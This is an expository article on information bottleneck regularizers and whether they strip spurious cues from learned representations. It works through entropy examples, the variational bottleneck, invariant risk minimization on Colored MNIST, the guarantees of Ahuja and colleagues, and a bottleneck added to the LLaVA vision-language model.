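# Information bottleneck regularizers and the removal of spurious cues

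## What an information bottleneck is and why it might remove misleading cues

An information bottleneck regularizer is an extra term in a model's training loss that grows with the amount of information the model's internal representation carries about its input. The ordinary prediction loss counteracts this penalty, because the model needs some of that information to predict accurately. Researchers add the penalty to improve accuracy on new data and resistance to tampered inputs, among other reasons. Many also hope that it will make the model discard the information that would have misled it. How reasonable that hope is depends on what "misleading" means.

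*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a classifier has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. The animal's shape is the intended signal, the feature that the designer wants the model to use and that still predicts the label after deployment. The landscape is a spurious cue, or proxy, which predicts the label in training but not in all the conditions where the model will run. Photographs also differ in ways unrelated to species, such as whether the animal faces left or right. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call such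 a variable a nuisance, defined as anything that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label.

The designer would like the model to ignore both the landscape and the facing direction, but only the landscape helps it predict the training labels. The model can therefore drop the facing direction without doing worse in training.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested the cow-on-the-beach example on real photographs. A commercial tagging service labeled a cow in an alpine pasture as a cow with confidence 0.99, but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside. Their main experiment used motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from ten camera locations misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new images from those same cameras and 41.04% of images from cameras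 at other locations. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the relative gap grew. The scenery around the animal therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also change with location, and a crop still contains a little background.

### Entropy, mutual information and sufficient representations

To say how much a landscape tells a model about a species, one needs a unit. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a label $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

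$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and so does the species label if half the photographs show cows. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning a second variable:

$$I(B;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid B).$$

It is zero when the two variables are independent, and it is symmetric.

Now let $B$ be the background, and suppose 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels stand on green. Before seeing the background, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the species. After seeing green, the observer gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a 90–10 split. Seeing beige leaves the same amount. The background therefore carries $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits about the label. The facing direction carries none, and the shape carries the full bit if it always determines the species.

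A representation $Z$ is whatever the model computes from the input $X$, possibly with some randomness. Because $Z$ depends on the label $Y$ only through $X$, the data processing inequality guarantees that $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$. For example, no computation on a photograph can add information about the species that the photograph lacked. Achille and Soatto call a representation sufficient when $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$. A minimal representation has the smallest $I(X;Z)$ of all sufficient representations.

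If one boils each photograph down to three binary features (shape, background, facing direction), the definitions give concrete numbers.

| What $Z$ keeps | $I(X;Z)$, bits | $I(Z;Y)$, bits | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, background, facing direction | 2.469 | 1 | Yes |
| Shape and background | 1.469 | 1 | Yes |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | Yes, and minimal |
| Background only | 1 | 0.531 | No |
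| Facing direction only | 1 | 0 | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | No |

The minimal sufficient representation drops both the facing direction and the background, even though the background predicts the label fairly well. Once the shape is known, the background provides no further information about the label, and keeping it would add 0.469 bits to the representation.

This outcome depends on shape determining the species in every photograph. If some photographs are so blurred that shape gives the wrong answer, the background adds information about the label in training, and a sufficient representation has to keep it. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) name these two situations in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The intended signal is fully informative when it contains all the information the input has about the label, and partially informative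 when the rest of the input, including the spurious cue, adds more. They treat blurred images as the rare exception and think the signal is fully informative in most datasets with human labels, because people label the animal and not the field it stands in. That seems fair for cows, but it is much less obvious for labels that come from noisy measurements or from people guessing.

### The bottleneck objective

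Exact minimal sufficient representations are mostly found in small examples. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), most distributions do not have them, so one must give up some sufficiency to gain compression.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, set out this trade-off well before the current wave of deep learning. Their motivating case was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave it came from, yet it preserves the words, so one can compress a recording enormously without losing what a transcriber cares about. The older theory of lossy compression requires the engineer to supply a distortion function, a formula for how bad each kind of error is, and for speech nobody knows the right one. Tishby and colleagues replaced the formula with a second variable $Y$ and defined the relevant part of $X$ as the part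 that is informative about $Y$. Writing $Z$ for the compressed version, they minimize

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

In this form, $\beta$ multiplies the prediction term. When $\beta = 0$, every input maps to the same code, and as $\beta$ grows, the code becomes arbitrarily detailed.

Most of the deep learning literature turns the convention round. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, maximize

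$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z),$$

so that a larger $\beta$ means more compression. The two problems are the same up to replacing $\beta$ by $1/\beta$, but a reader who misses the swap, which *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) flags in its survey of these objectives, will read results backwards. The confusion has not gone away. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, state the 1999 version in their background section and then put $\beta$ on compression in their own objective. From this point on, $\beta$ is always the weight on the compression term.

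For the table of photographs, the objective gives shape alone a score of $1 - \beta$, shape and background together $1 - 1.469\beta$, background alone $0.531 - \beta$, and the empty representation zero. Shape alone scores highest for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the empty representation scores highest for every dataset, because $Z$ can never hold more information about the label than about the input.

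Tishby and colleagues also derived the form that an optimal encoder must take, and it is the clearest guide to what the objective merges and what it keeps apart. With $\beta$ on the compression term it reads

$$p(z\mid x) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\big]\Big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The exponent depends on the input only through $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given that input. Two photographs with the same label probabilities therefore receive the same distribution of codes, however else they differ. If shape alone determines the label probabilities, a cow in a pasture and a cow on a beach receive the same distribution. If the training data make "cow" less probable for the beach photograph,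 the objective favors encoding the two differently unless $\beta$ is large enough.

The theory defines relevance as information about $Y$ under the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, which the 1999 paper takes as given. In machine learning, this is the distribution that the training data are drawn from. If a pasture appears with cows nine times out of ten in that distribution, it is relevant by definition, and the objective has no term for whether the association will continue to hold.

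### The variational bottleneck

For a neural network that processes images, neither mutual information term can be computed directly. Exact solutions exist when all the variables are discrete or jointly Gaussian, but hardly any interesting tasks meet either condition. Alemi and colleagues addressed this by bounding both terms. Most people encounter the information bottleneck through the resulting method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB).

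The information bottleneck uses a noisy encoder. For a photograph $x$, the network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$, and the code $z$ is drawn at random from the Gaussian distribution with those parameters instead of being a fixed vector. The noise makes compression meaningful because a continuous code without it could store any number of bits in its decimal places. Adding noise makes nearby values hard to tell apart, which limits how much information the code can carry.

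Take the prediction term first. From the definition of mutual information,

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big].$$

Computing the true $p(y\mid z)$ would mean averaging over every input that could have produced $z$. Alemi and colleagues put a second network in its place, the decoder $q(y\mid z)$, which guesses the label from the code. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the decoder's average log-probability cannot exceed that of the true distribution, and so

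$$I(Z;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid z)\big].$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ depends only on the data, so we can drop it from the training objective. The remaining term is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that classifiers are already trained to minimize.

The compression term needs a bound in the opposite direction. One can write it as an average distance between the code distribution of one input and the code distribution over all inputs together:

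$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big].$$

The overall distribution $p(z)$ is again out of reach. The way out is to choose a fixed distribution $r(z)$, called the prior, and measure distances to that. Alemi and colleagues use a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The substitution changes the average distance by a known amount:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big] \;\ge\; I(X;Z).$$

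The left-hand side is easy to compute and never falls below the true mutual information, although it can sit well above it. Putting the two bounds together and averaging over $N$ training examples gives the loss:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big]\Big).$$

One practical obstacle remains. Training adjusts the encoder by following gradients, and a random draw sits between the encoder's outputs and the loss. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, had already solved this problem for a related model with what they call the reparameterization trick. Rather than drawing $z$ directly, one draws a standard Gaussian number $\epsilon$, which does not depend on the network at all, and sets

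$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon.$$

The distribution of $z$ is unchanged, but $z$ is now a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so gradients can pass through it. The more obvious estimator also gives correct gradients on average, but Kingma and Welling rejected it because of its high variance.

For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior the penalty has a closed form. In one dimension it is

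$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

in natural units, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits. A code with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ matches the prior exactly and costs nothing. Moving the mean away from zero costs bits, and so does shrinking the noise. Suppose the encoder uses a single coordinate to signal the species, with a mean of $+m$ for cows and $-m$ for camels, and the decoder goes by the sign of $z$.

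| Distance $m$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Penalty, bits | Decoder errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | practically none |

Halving the noise from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.46 bits to the penalty and removes most of the errors. Reducing it further to 0.1 adds another 2.15 bits and removes the remaining 2.3% error rate, so a sizable $\beta$ would keep the noise above 0.1. A code with only two possible means can never carry more than one bit, so the last two rows also overstate the information in $Z$. The formula doesn't depend on what the coordinate means, so every figure in the penalty column would be the same if the encoder signaled green and beige instead of cow and camel.

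Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a code of 256 coordinates. Their network misclassified 1.13% of the test images at $\beta = 10^{-3}$, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. At the best settings, the upper bound on the information in the code was between 10 and 100 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits, so even a well-tuned VIB model may be far from minimal. The training and test digits come from the same source and contain no spurious cue, so the experiment only tests whether the bottleneck reduces overfitting.

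The same paper compares VIB with an earlier method, the variational fair autoencoder, which requires the user to specify which parts of the input the model should ignore. Alemi and colleagues write that with VIB, the model can find the irrelevant parts by itself. If "irrelevant" covered spurious cues, nobody would need to know in advance what the misleading cue was. Others have since applied the penalty in new settings with similar hopes. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, use it on agents that learn by trial and error, and Galliamov and colleagues apply it to a layer of human-readable concepts, partly to keep spurious information out of them.

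### Environments, invariance and Colored MNIST

Another approach starts from the observation that pooling data into a single dataset hides the evidence needed to identify misleading cues. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that the training data come from separate environments, which are distributions over the same variables under different conditions. For example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country might show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between the label "cow" and the color green is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which reveals that green is a misleading cue. The link between the label and the cow's shape stays the same.

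The default way to train a model, empirical risk minimization or ERM, pools the environments and minimizes the average loss. It throws the variation away. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, keeps it as a constraint. Write $\Phi$ for the map from input to representation, $w$ for the classifier on top, and $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$. Then IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

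The constraint requires a representation for which the same classifier is the best possible in each environment. Without it, the problem is ERM again. The exact version is hard to optimize, so Arjovsky and colleagues train with an approximation called IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor of 1 and penalizes the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to that factor. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient is not zero and the penalty is positive.

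A small regression problem from the same paper shows what the constraint detects. A cause $X_1$ produces $Y$, and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$. Both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which changes between environments, while $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. Only the second rule is invariant and still works if someone later tampers with $X_2$. It also fits the training data much worse, which is why ERM does not produce it.

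Arjovsky and colleagues built an image task on the same principle, Colored MNIST, and it has become a standard test for spurious cues. The construction takes three steps:

1. Each digit from 0 to 4 gets the preliminary label 0, and each digit from 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. A random 25% of these labels flip, which gives the final label.
3. Each image turns red or green according to the final label, with some exceptions. The color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% of the time in the other, and 10% of the time in the test environment.

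The digit, which is the intended signal, predicts the final label with 75% accuracy in every environment, and no rule based on the digit can do better because the flips are random. The color, which is the spurious cue, has 85% accuracy over the two training environments together, if they are equally large, but only 10% in the test.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
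| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores color | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network relies on color and does far worse than chance once the color reverses. IRM comes within about six points of a network trained on images without color. That result is impressive, but the problem was made to suit the method, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of IRMv1 on variants in which color, not the digit, is the stable feature.

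Measuring information in bits, as in the cow example, shows why Colored MNIST is a hard case for compression. In the pooled training data, knowing whether the digit is above 4 gives 0.19 bits of information about the label, and knowing the color gives 0.39. Together they give about 0.49, less than the sum but more than either alone. The color is based on the final label, after the random flips, so it carries information about those flips that the digit doesn't. In the terms of Ahuja and colleagues, the digit is only partially informative. In the photographs of cows and camels, by contrast, shape fully determined the label. IRM also has an advantage over a plain bottleneck because it uses information about which environment each training image came from.

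### Three views of what compression removes

The most hopeful view, which extends Achille and Soatto's results about nuisances, is that compression removes spurious cues because the representation keeps only what the label requires. A more pessimistic view, close to a warning that Arjovsky and colleagues give about regularization in general, is that compression keeps whichever cue predicts the training label most strongly or with the least information, and that this will often be the spurious one. Methods such as that of Ahuja and colleagues, who add a bottleneck to invariant risk minimization (IRM), are based on an intermediate view that compression can be relied on only when something else, such as a difference between environments, shows which cue is spurious.

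## The case that compression removes spurious information

The hopeful view rests on a proof about nuisances. Achille and Soatto take a sufficient representation $Z$ and a nuisance $N$, which is independent of the label by definition, and suppose that $N$ affects $Z$ only through the input. Then

$$I(Z;N) \;\le\; I(X;Z) - I(X;Y).$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits the representation carries beyond those the label requires. The inequality follows from two bounds on $I(Z;Y,N)$, the information $Z$ holds about $Y$ and $N$ together. First, $Z$ depends on $Y$ and $N$ only through $X$, so $I(Z;Y,N) \le I(Z;X)$. Second, $Y$ and $N$ are independent, so $I(Z;Y,N) \ge I(Z;Y) + I(Z;N)$, where sufficiency makes $I(Z;Y)$ equal to $I(X;Y)$.

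A penalty that shrinks the surplus therefore limits how much information $Z$ can carry about every nuisance, including those the designer never thought of. In the photographs of cows and camels, a representation with all three features has a surplus of 1.469 bits, which is enough to encode the facing direction. Shape alone has no surplus, so it carries no information about anything independent of the species. When the input determines the label, the bound is also tight for at least one nuisance, so a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal. The bottleneck objective yields such a representation in the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, so the result supports a small penalty. A large one may destroy the sufficiency that the proof assumes.

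None of this applies to the landscape, which shares 0.531 bits with the species and so is not a nuisance. Achille and Soatto do mention spurious correlations, but they mean correlations between nuisances and labels in a particular training set. The correlation between cows and pasture holds across the whole distribution, where nine in ten cows appear on pasture.

The proof can be applied to the background by splitting the background into two variables. Let $V$ record whether the background is atypical for the species. The species and $V$ together determine the background, and $V$ is independent of the species because cows and camels have exceptions equally often. So $V$ is a nuisance with an entropy of 0.469 bits, which is exactly the excess information in a representation that keeps both shape and background. A minimal representation discards $V$, so it must also discard the background.

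This argument does not rule out a representation that encodes only the background. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the background alone carries no information about $V$, so the representation is perfectly insensitive to that nuisance. The sufficiency requirement rules it out, because the background gives the wrong species in one photograph out of ten. The case for compression therefore needs accuracy as a second premise.

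*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) addresses correlated features directly and clarifies what "removing" the background can mean. If the target factor fully determines the representation, then the other factors and the nuisances do not influence the representation once the target is known. A representation that encodes only shape meets this condition. It is still correlated with the background, so guessing "pasture" whenever it indicates "cow" is right 90% of the time, but it contains no information about the landscape beyond what the species implies.

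### Two features that both predict the label

Ahuja and colleagues supply the second premise with a small example, essentially the photographs without the facing direction. The intended feature is a fair coin flip and equals the label. The spurious feature matches the label with probability $p$, which is above one half and may differ between environments.

At $p = 0.9$, keeping both features takes 1.47 bits and keeping either alone takes 1 bit, as with shape and background. The penalty is therefore the same for either feature alone, but the intended feature is more accurate, with zero error compared with 10% for the spurious one. Keeping both also gives zero error, but with a larger penalty.

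How strongly the objective favors this answer depends on $p$. The intended feature carries 1 bit of information about the label, and the spurious feature carries $1 - H(p)$ bits, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $p$. The intended feature therefore carries $H(p)$ bits more than the spurious one.

| $p$ | Errors with the spurious feature alone | Cost of keeping both, bits | Lead of the intended feature, bits |
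|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0 |

At $p = 0.99$, only one photograph in a hundred provides evidence for relying on the animal's shape over the other feature. At $p = 1$, the two features are identical in training, so no objective that depends only on the training distribution can separate them.

Under the objective $I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X;Z)$, keeping only the intended feature scores higher than keeping both features by the same quantity times the penalty weight, or $\beta H(p)$. With $\beta = 0.001$ and $p = 0.99$, that is 0.00008 bits, a difference that imperfect training could easily miss. The nuisance proof requires a small $\beta$, which also makes the objective's value nearly the same whether or not the cue is kept.

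### The guarantee for fully informative signals

In this example a classifier can use the cue and still make no training errors. Ahuja and colleagues consider linear classifiers that predict "cow" when

$$w_{\text{inv}}\big(x_{\text{inv}} - \tfrac12\big) + w_{\text{spu}}\big(x_{\text{spu}} - \tfrac12\big) \ge 0.$$

As long as $w_{\text{inv}}$ exceeds the absolute value of $w_{\text{spu}}$, the intended feature determines the prediction whenever both features are 0 or 1. ERM can return any of these classifiers. So can IRM under zero-one loss, which counts errors, because each classifier is already optimal in every environment, and collecting more environments does not rule any of them out.

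The classifier can fail when the spurious feature takes a new value. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the input is a cow ($x_{\text{inv}} = 1$) against a background less like a pasture than any in training ($x_{\text{spu}} = -1$). The score is $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, so the classifier predicts "camel".

The fully informative half of their Theorem 4 shows that an entropy penalty prevents this kind of failure. It concerns IB-ERM, which adds the penalty to ERM, and it makes the following assumptions:

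1. An invertible linear map produces the input from intended features $Z_{\text{inv}}$, of which there are at least two, and spurious features $Z_{\text{spu}}$.
2. The label depends on which side of a fixed hyperplane $Z_{\text{inv}}$ lies, with a random flip of probability $q < \tfrac12$. The flips are independent of all the features, and $q$ is the same in every environment.
3. In training, the intended features are bounded, and the hyperplane separates them with a positive margin.
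4. In deployment, the intended features take only values that also occur in training, though perhaps with different frequencies. The spurious features may take any value.
5. In each training environment, $Z_{\text{spu}} = A Z_{\text{inv}} + V$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $V$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of $Z_{\text{inv}}$. The noise is either continuous or takes at least two values in each component.
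6. Among the linear predictors with an average training error of at most $q$, IB-ERM finds one whose output has the lowest entropy. For continuous outputs, a little added noise keeps the entropy from falling without limit, and a minimum size for the weights prevents the method from cutting entropy by shrinking the output.

Under these assumptions, every solution of IB-ERM and of IB-IRM has error $q$, the lowest possible, in every environment that satisfies them. Plain ERM and IRM fail because their solutions include classifiers that rely on the cue.

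The proof is the nuisance argument again, with an accuracy constraint on top. Suppose that an optimal predictor gives weight $\Phi_{\text{spu}}$ to the spurious features and $\Phi_{\text{inv}}$ to the intended ones. Substituting assumption 5, its output is

$$(\Phi_{\text{inv}} + \Phi_{\text{spu}} A)\cdot Z_{\text{inv}} \;+\; \Phi_{\text{spu}}\cdot V.$$

We now delete the last term. The original predictor falls on the correct side of the hyperplane for every value the noise can take. Since the noise has mean zero, it can shift the predictor in either direction, so the shortened predictor also falls on the correct side and its error is still $q$. Its entropy is lower, because adding independent bounded noise to a variable always raises the entropy. The original predictor was therefore not optimal, so an optimal predictor must have $\Phi_{\text{spu}} = 0$.

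So the penalty acts on the cue's noise, the part that the intended signal does not determine. If $V$ were zero, the two predictors would give the same output on every training example, and there would be nothing for the proof to remove. This case is the linear counterpart of the tie at $p = 1$.

The result depends heavily on several of the assumptions. The intended signal is fully informative because the flips in assumption 2 are independent. In the partially informative half of the theorem, which concerns regression, IB-ERM fails, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that with real data one does not know which case applies. Assumption 6 requires the training error to be as low as the label noise permits, and a designer rarely knows that level. Assumption 4 is unavoidable, since Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if intended features are bounded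 and separable in training but may take new values later. One can tilt the hyperplane slightly without changing any training label, and nothing in the data shows which version is right.

Another of their results limits when the bottleneck helps. If every combination of intended and spurious values that occurs in deployment also occurs in training, ERM already reaches error $q$ without the penalty, even when its classifier uses the cue. For example, ERM has this guarantee if the only change is how often cows stand in pastures and the training set includes some cows in deserts. Theorem 4 improves on this for cues that move outside their training range, such as a new kind of landscape.

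### How fast the cue loses its influence

That comparison assumes that training runs to the end. In the two-feature example, gradient descent on the ordinary loss eventually drives the ratio of the spurious weight to the intended weight to zero, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues quantify in Theorem 5 how much a penalty speeds this up. They analyze an exponential loss, treat gradient descent as a continuous process, and penalize the variance of the classifier's output with weight $\beta$. The variance stands in for entropy because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so limiting the variance limits the entropy.

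With the penalty, the ratio $|w_{\text{spu}}/w_{\text{inv}}|$ falls to a chosen level $\epsilon$ in a time below

$$T = \frac{W_0\big(1/(2\beta)\big)}{2(1-p)\,\epsilon},$$

where $p$ is the average over the training environments and $W_0(a)$ is the number $w$ that solves $w e^w = a$. In the same time, the ratio under ERM is still at least

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1+2p}{3-2p}}{\ln(1+T)}.$$

The time $T$ grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, while the ERM ratio shrinks only with the logarithm of time. For $p = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.58$, the penalized classifier reaches a ratio of 0.001 while the ERM classifier's ratio is still at least 0.09.

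The factor $1-p$ in the denominator again reflects how often the cue fails in training. Raising $p$ from $0.9$ to $0.99$ makes the time bound ten times larger, and at $p = 1$ there is no bound. The theorem covers two binary features and a linear classifier, so it is better evidence for a mechanism than for the size of the effect in a deep network.

### Experiments in which the label ignores the cue

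Ahuja and colleagues ran IB-ERM on several tasks that they classify as fully informative. The clearest result comes from a synthetic version of the cow problem, Example 2 of the linear unit tests, a suite of small tests. Each input has a group of animal features and a group of background features, and the animal features alone determine the label. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the three training environments. The background features are also a hundred times larger, which makes them easier to learn from. ERM had a test error of 0.42, barely better than guessing. IB-ERM had an error of 0.00, the same as an "oracle" classifier trained on data with the correlation removed. With six environments, the error was 0.37 for ERM and 0.02 for IB-ERM.

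A penalty on the size of the weights would probably have done worse here, because the animal features are small and need large weights to have any effect. A penalty on the output's variance isn't biased against small features.

The image experiments show smaller gains.

| Task | Spurious cue | ERM accuracy | IB-ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | Color of the digit | 60.3% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 49.8% | 56.4% |
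| COCO | Color behind the object | 22.7% | 31.7% |

CS-CMNIST is a variant of Colored MNIST with ten classes, one per digit, each assigned a color. In one training environment, every digit has its assigned color. In the other, 90% do and the rest have random colors. At test time, all colors are random. The label is always the true digit, with no random flips that color could help predict, so the digit is fully informative. In the original Colored MNIST, where the digit is only partially informative, the penalty alone did not recover the digit.

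The 11.5-point gain on CS-CMNIST is far larger than the variation between runs, about one point. Ahuja and colleagues also chose the penalty weight using only data that resembled the training set, so the method did not need data from the shifted distribution. However, IB-ERM closed only about 30% of the gap to an oracle network, which reached 99.0%. Their summary that IB-ERM comes close to the oracle on all the fully informative tasks therefore overstates its performance on CS-CMNIST.

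It is also unclear whether Theorem 4 explains the gain. Roughly 2,000 of the 40,000 training images have a random color, so training includes digits in the wrong color. A network that learned to classify all such combinations correctly would have little trouble with the test. ERM's 60% looks more like the result of slow learning from a small number of exceptions, which is the subject of Theorem 5.

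The COCO task comes closer to the conditions of Theorem 4. In training, each of ten kinds of object appears against its own background color 80% of the time, and the test uses colors absent from training. Ahuja and colleagues used a default penalty weight without tuning it, which makes the nine-point gain more credible, though 31.7% is still a poor result.

Terra Incognita uses the wildlife camera photographs of Beery and colleagues and holds out one camera location for testing. The evidence here is weaker. The averages come from three runs, the standard deviation for ERM is 4.4 points, and IRM without any bottleneck reached 54.6%. Lighting, vegetation and the mix of species differ between locations, so a gain in accuracy does not show which of these the network stopped using. The task is fully informative only if the labelers could identify each animal without the scenery.

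### When training examples are scarce

A small training set creates misleading cues of its own. Suppose a sample has five photographs of cows and five of camels, along with a thousand binary nuisance features, which are unrelated to species in the full distribution. The chance that at least one of these features perfectly separates the cows from the camels in the sample is about 86%.

Computed on the sample alone, the exact bottleneck objective would give this accidental cue the same score as the animal's shape, just as it does at $p = 1$. The argument for compression therefore has to come from learning theory. Igl and colleagues cite bounds on worst-case test error, and the features that minimize these bounds are more compressed when there are fewer examples.

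They tested the idea on synthetic data before turning to agents. Each example belongs to one of five classes and consists of 100 numbers, which encode the class in two ways:

- A noisy pattern fills the whole vector. Each class has several such patterns, and the experimenters vary how many.
- A shorter pattern of 20 numbers overwrites part of the vector at one of three positions.

Only the short patterns carry over to the test set, so test performance shows how much a network relies on them. Igl and colleagues call an encoding more general when it uses fewer patterns per class, because each pattern then applies to more of the data. Increasing the number of long patterns makes the long encoding less general and pushes any network toward the short one.

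All the networks fitted the training data perfectly. Most of the regularization methods, including weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units), performed about equally well on the test data. VIB was the exception, relying more on the shared encoding when there were few examples and when the two encodings differed only slightly in generality. Igl and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving numbers in the text, and report that the pattern held across a range of settings.

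The result is more favorable to compression than the exact theory would predict. Either encoding is enough to identify the class almost perfectly, and a code that records only the class needs $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits with either one. The ideal objective therefore barely distinguishes between them, yet VIB favored the encoding that transferred. A plausible explanation is that a network under pressure to compress has to map all the patterns of a class to nearby codes, which is easier to learn when each pattern recurs often. In this experiment, the more general encoding was also the one that remained in the test data. A green background recurs across cow photographs too, so the experiment doesn't guarantee the same outcome when the spurious cue is the simpler one.

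### A bottleneck inside a vision-language model

More recent work applies the penalty to much larger networks. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a bottleneck to LLaVA-v1.5, using a method called Vittle. LLaVA-v1.5 is an open model that answers questions about images, and its language component has about 7 billion parameters.

Vittle puts its bottleneck after layer 24 of the language model's 32 layers, where the model represents each piece of the image and text as a vector. Two small networks, one for image pieces and one for text pieces, serve as VIB encoders that turn each vector into a noisy one. The loss includes a KL penalty for each encoder. One version of Vittle uses a fixed standard Gaussian as the prior, and another learns the prior's mean and variance during training.

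By the end of training, the layers above receive a mixture that is half noisy vector and half original vector. The original vector bypasses the KL penalty, so the penalty does not limit how much information about the input reaches the answer. Vittle is therefore a weaker test of compression than a standard VIB.

Oh and colleagues evaluated it under 30 distribution shifts. They created 27 of these from one set of image questions by altering the images, the text or both in nine ways each, for example by changing the brightness or adding typing errors. GPT-4o graded the answers, and higher scores are better.

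| Training method | Unaltered | Images altered | Text altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Weight decay | 74.1 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| Vittle, learned prior | 76.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| Vittle, fixed prior | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 |

With the fixed prior, Vittle gained between 0.8 and 2.1 points on the three groups of altered inputs and lost 1.7 points on unaltered ones. The gains are small but consistent, and weight decay did not match them. Vittle also did better than standard training on nine altered versions of a test in which the model must say whether an object is present in an image.

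The other three shifts are collections of unusual questions from real users. The learned prior did better on these, raising the scores from 51.6 to 54.6, from 156.9 to 168.8 and from 60.0 to 60.4. The fixed prior raised the first two scores but slightly lowered the third, to 59.7. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks hardly changed: it was 50.9% with standard training, and 51.1% and 50.9% with the two versions of Vittle.

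Oh and colleagues explain the robustness by showing that altered and unaltered inputs end up closer together inside the model. A measure of the distance between their distributions fell from 0.068 to 0.047 with the fixed prior and 0.048 with the learned one. Their theory also says that robustness should be greater when the effective mutual information difference is lower. This quantity compares how relevant the model's answers are to its inputs before and after a shift. It was lower for the learned prior (0.021 against 0.025), but the fixed prior did better on the altered questions, so it does not rank the two versions correctly.

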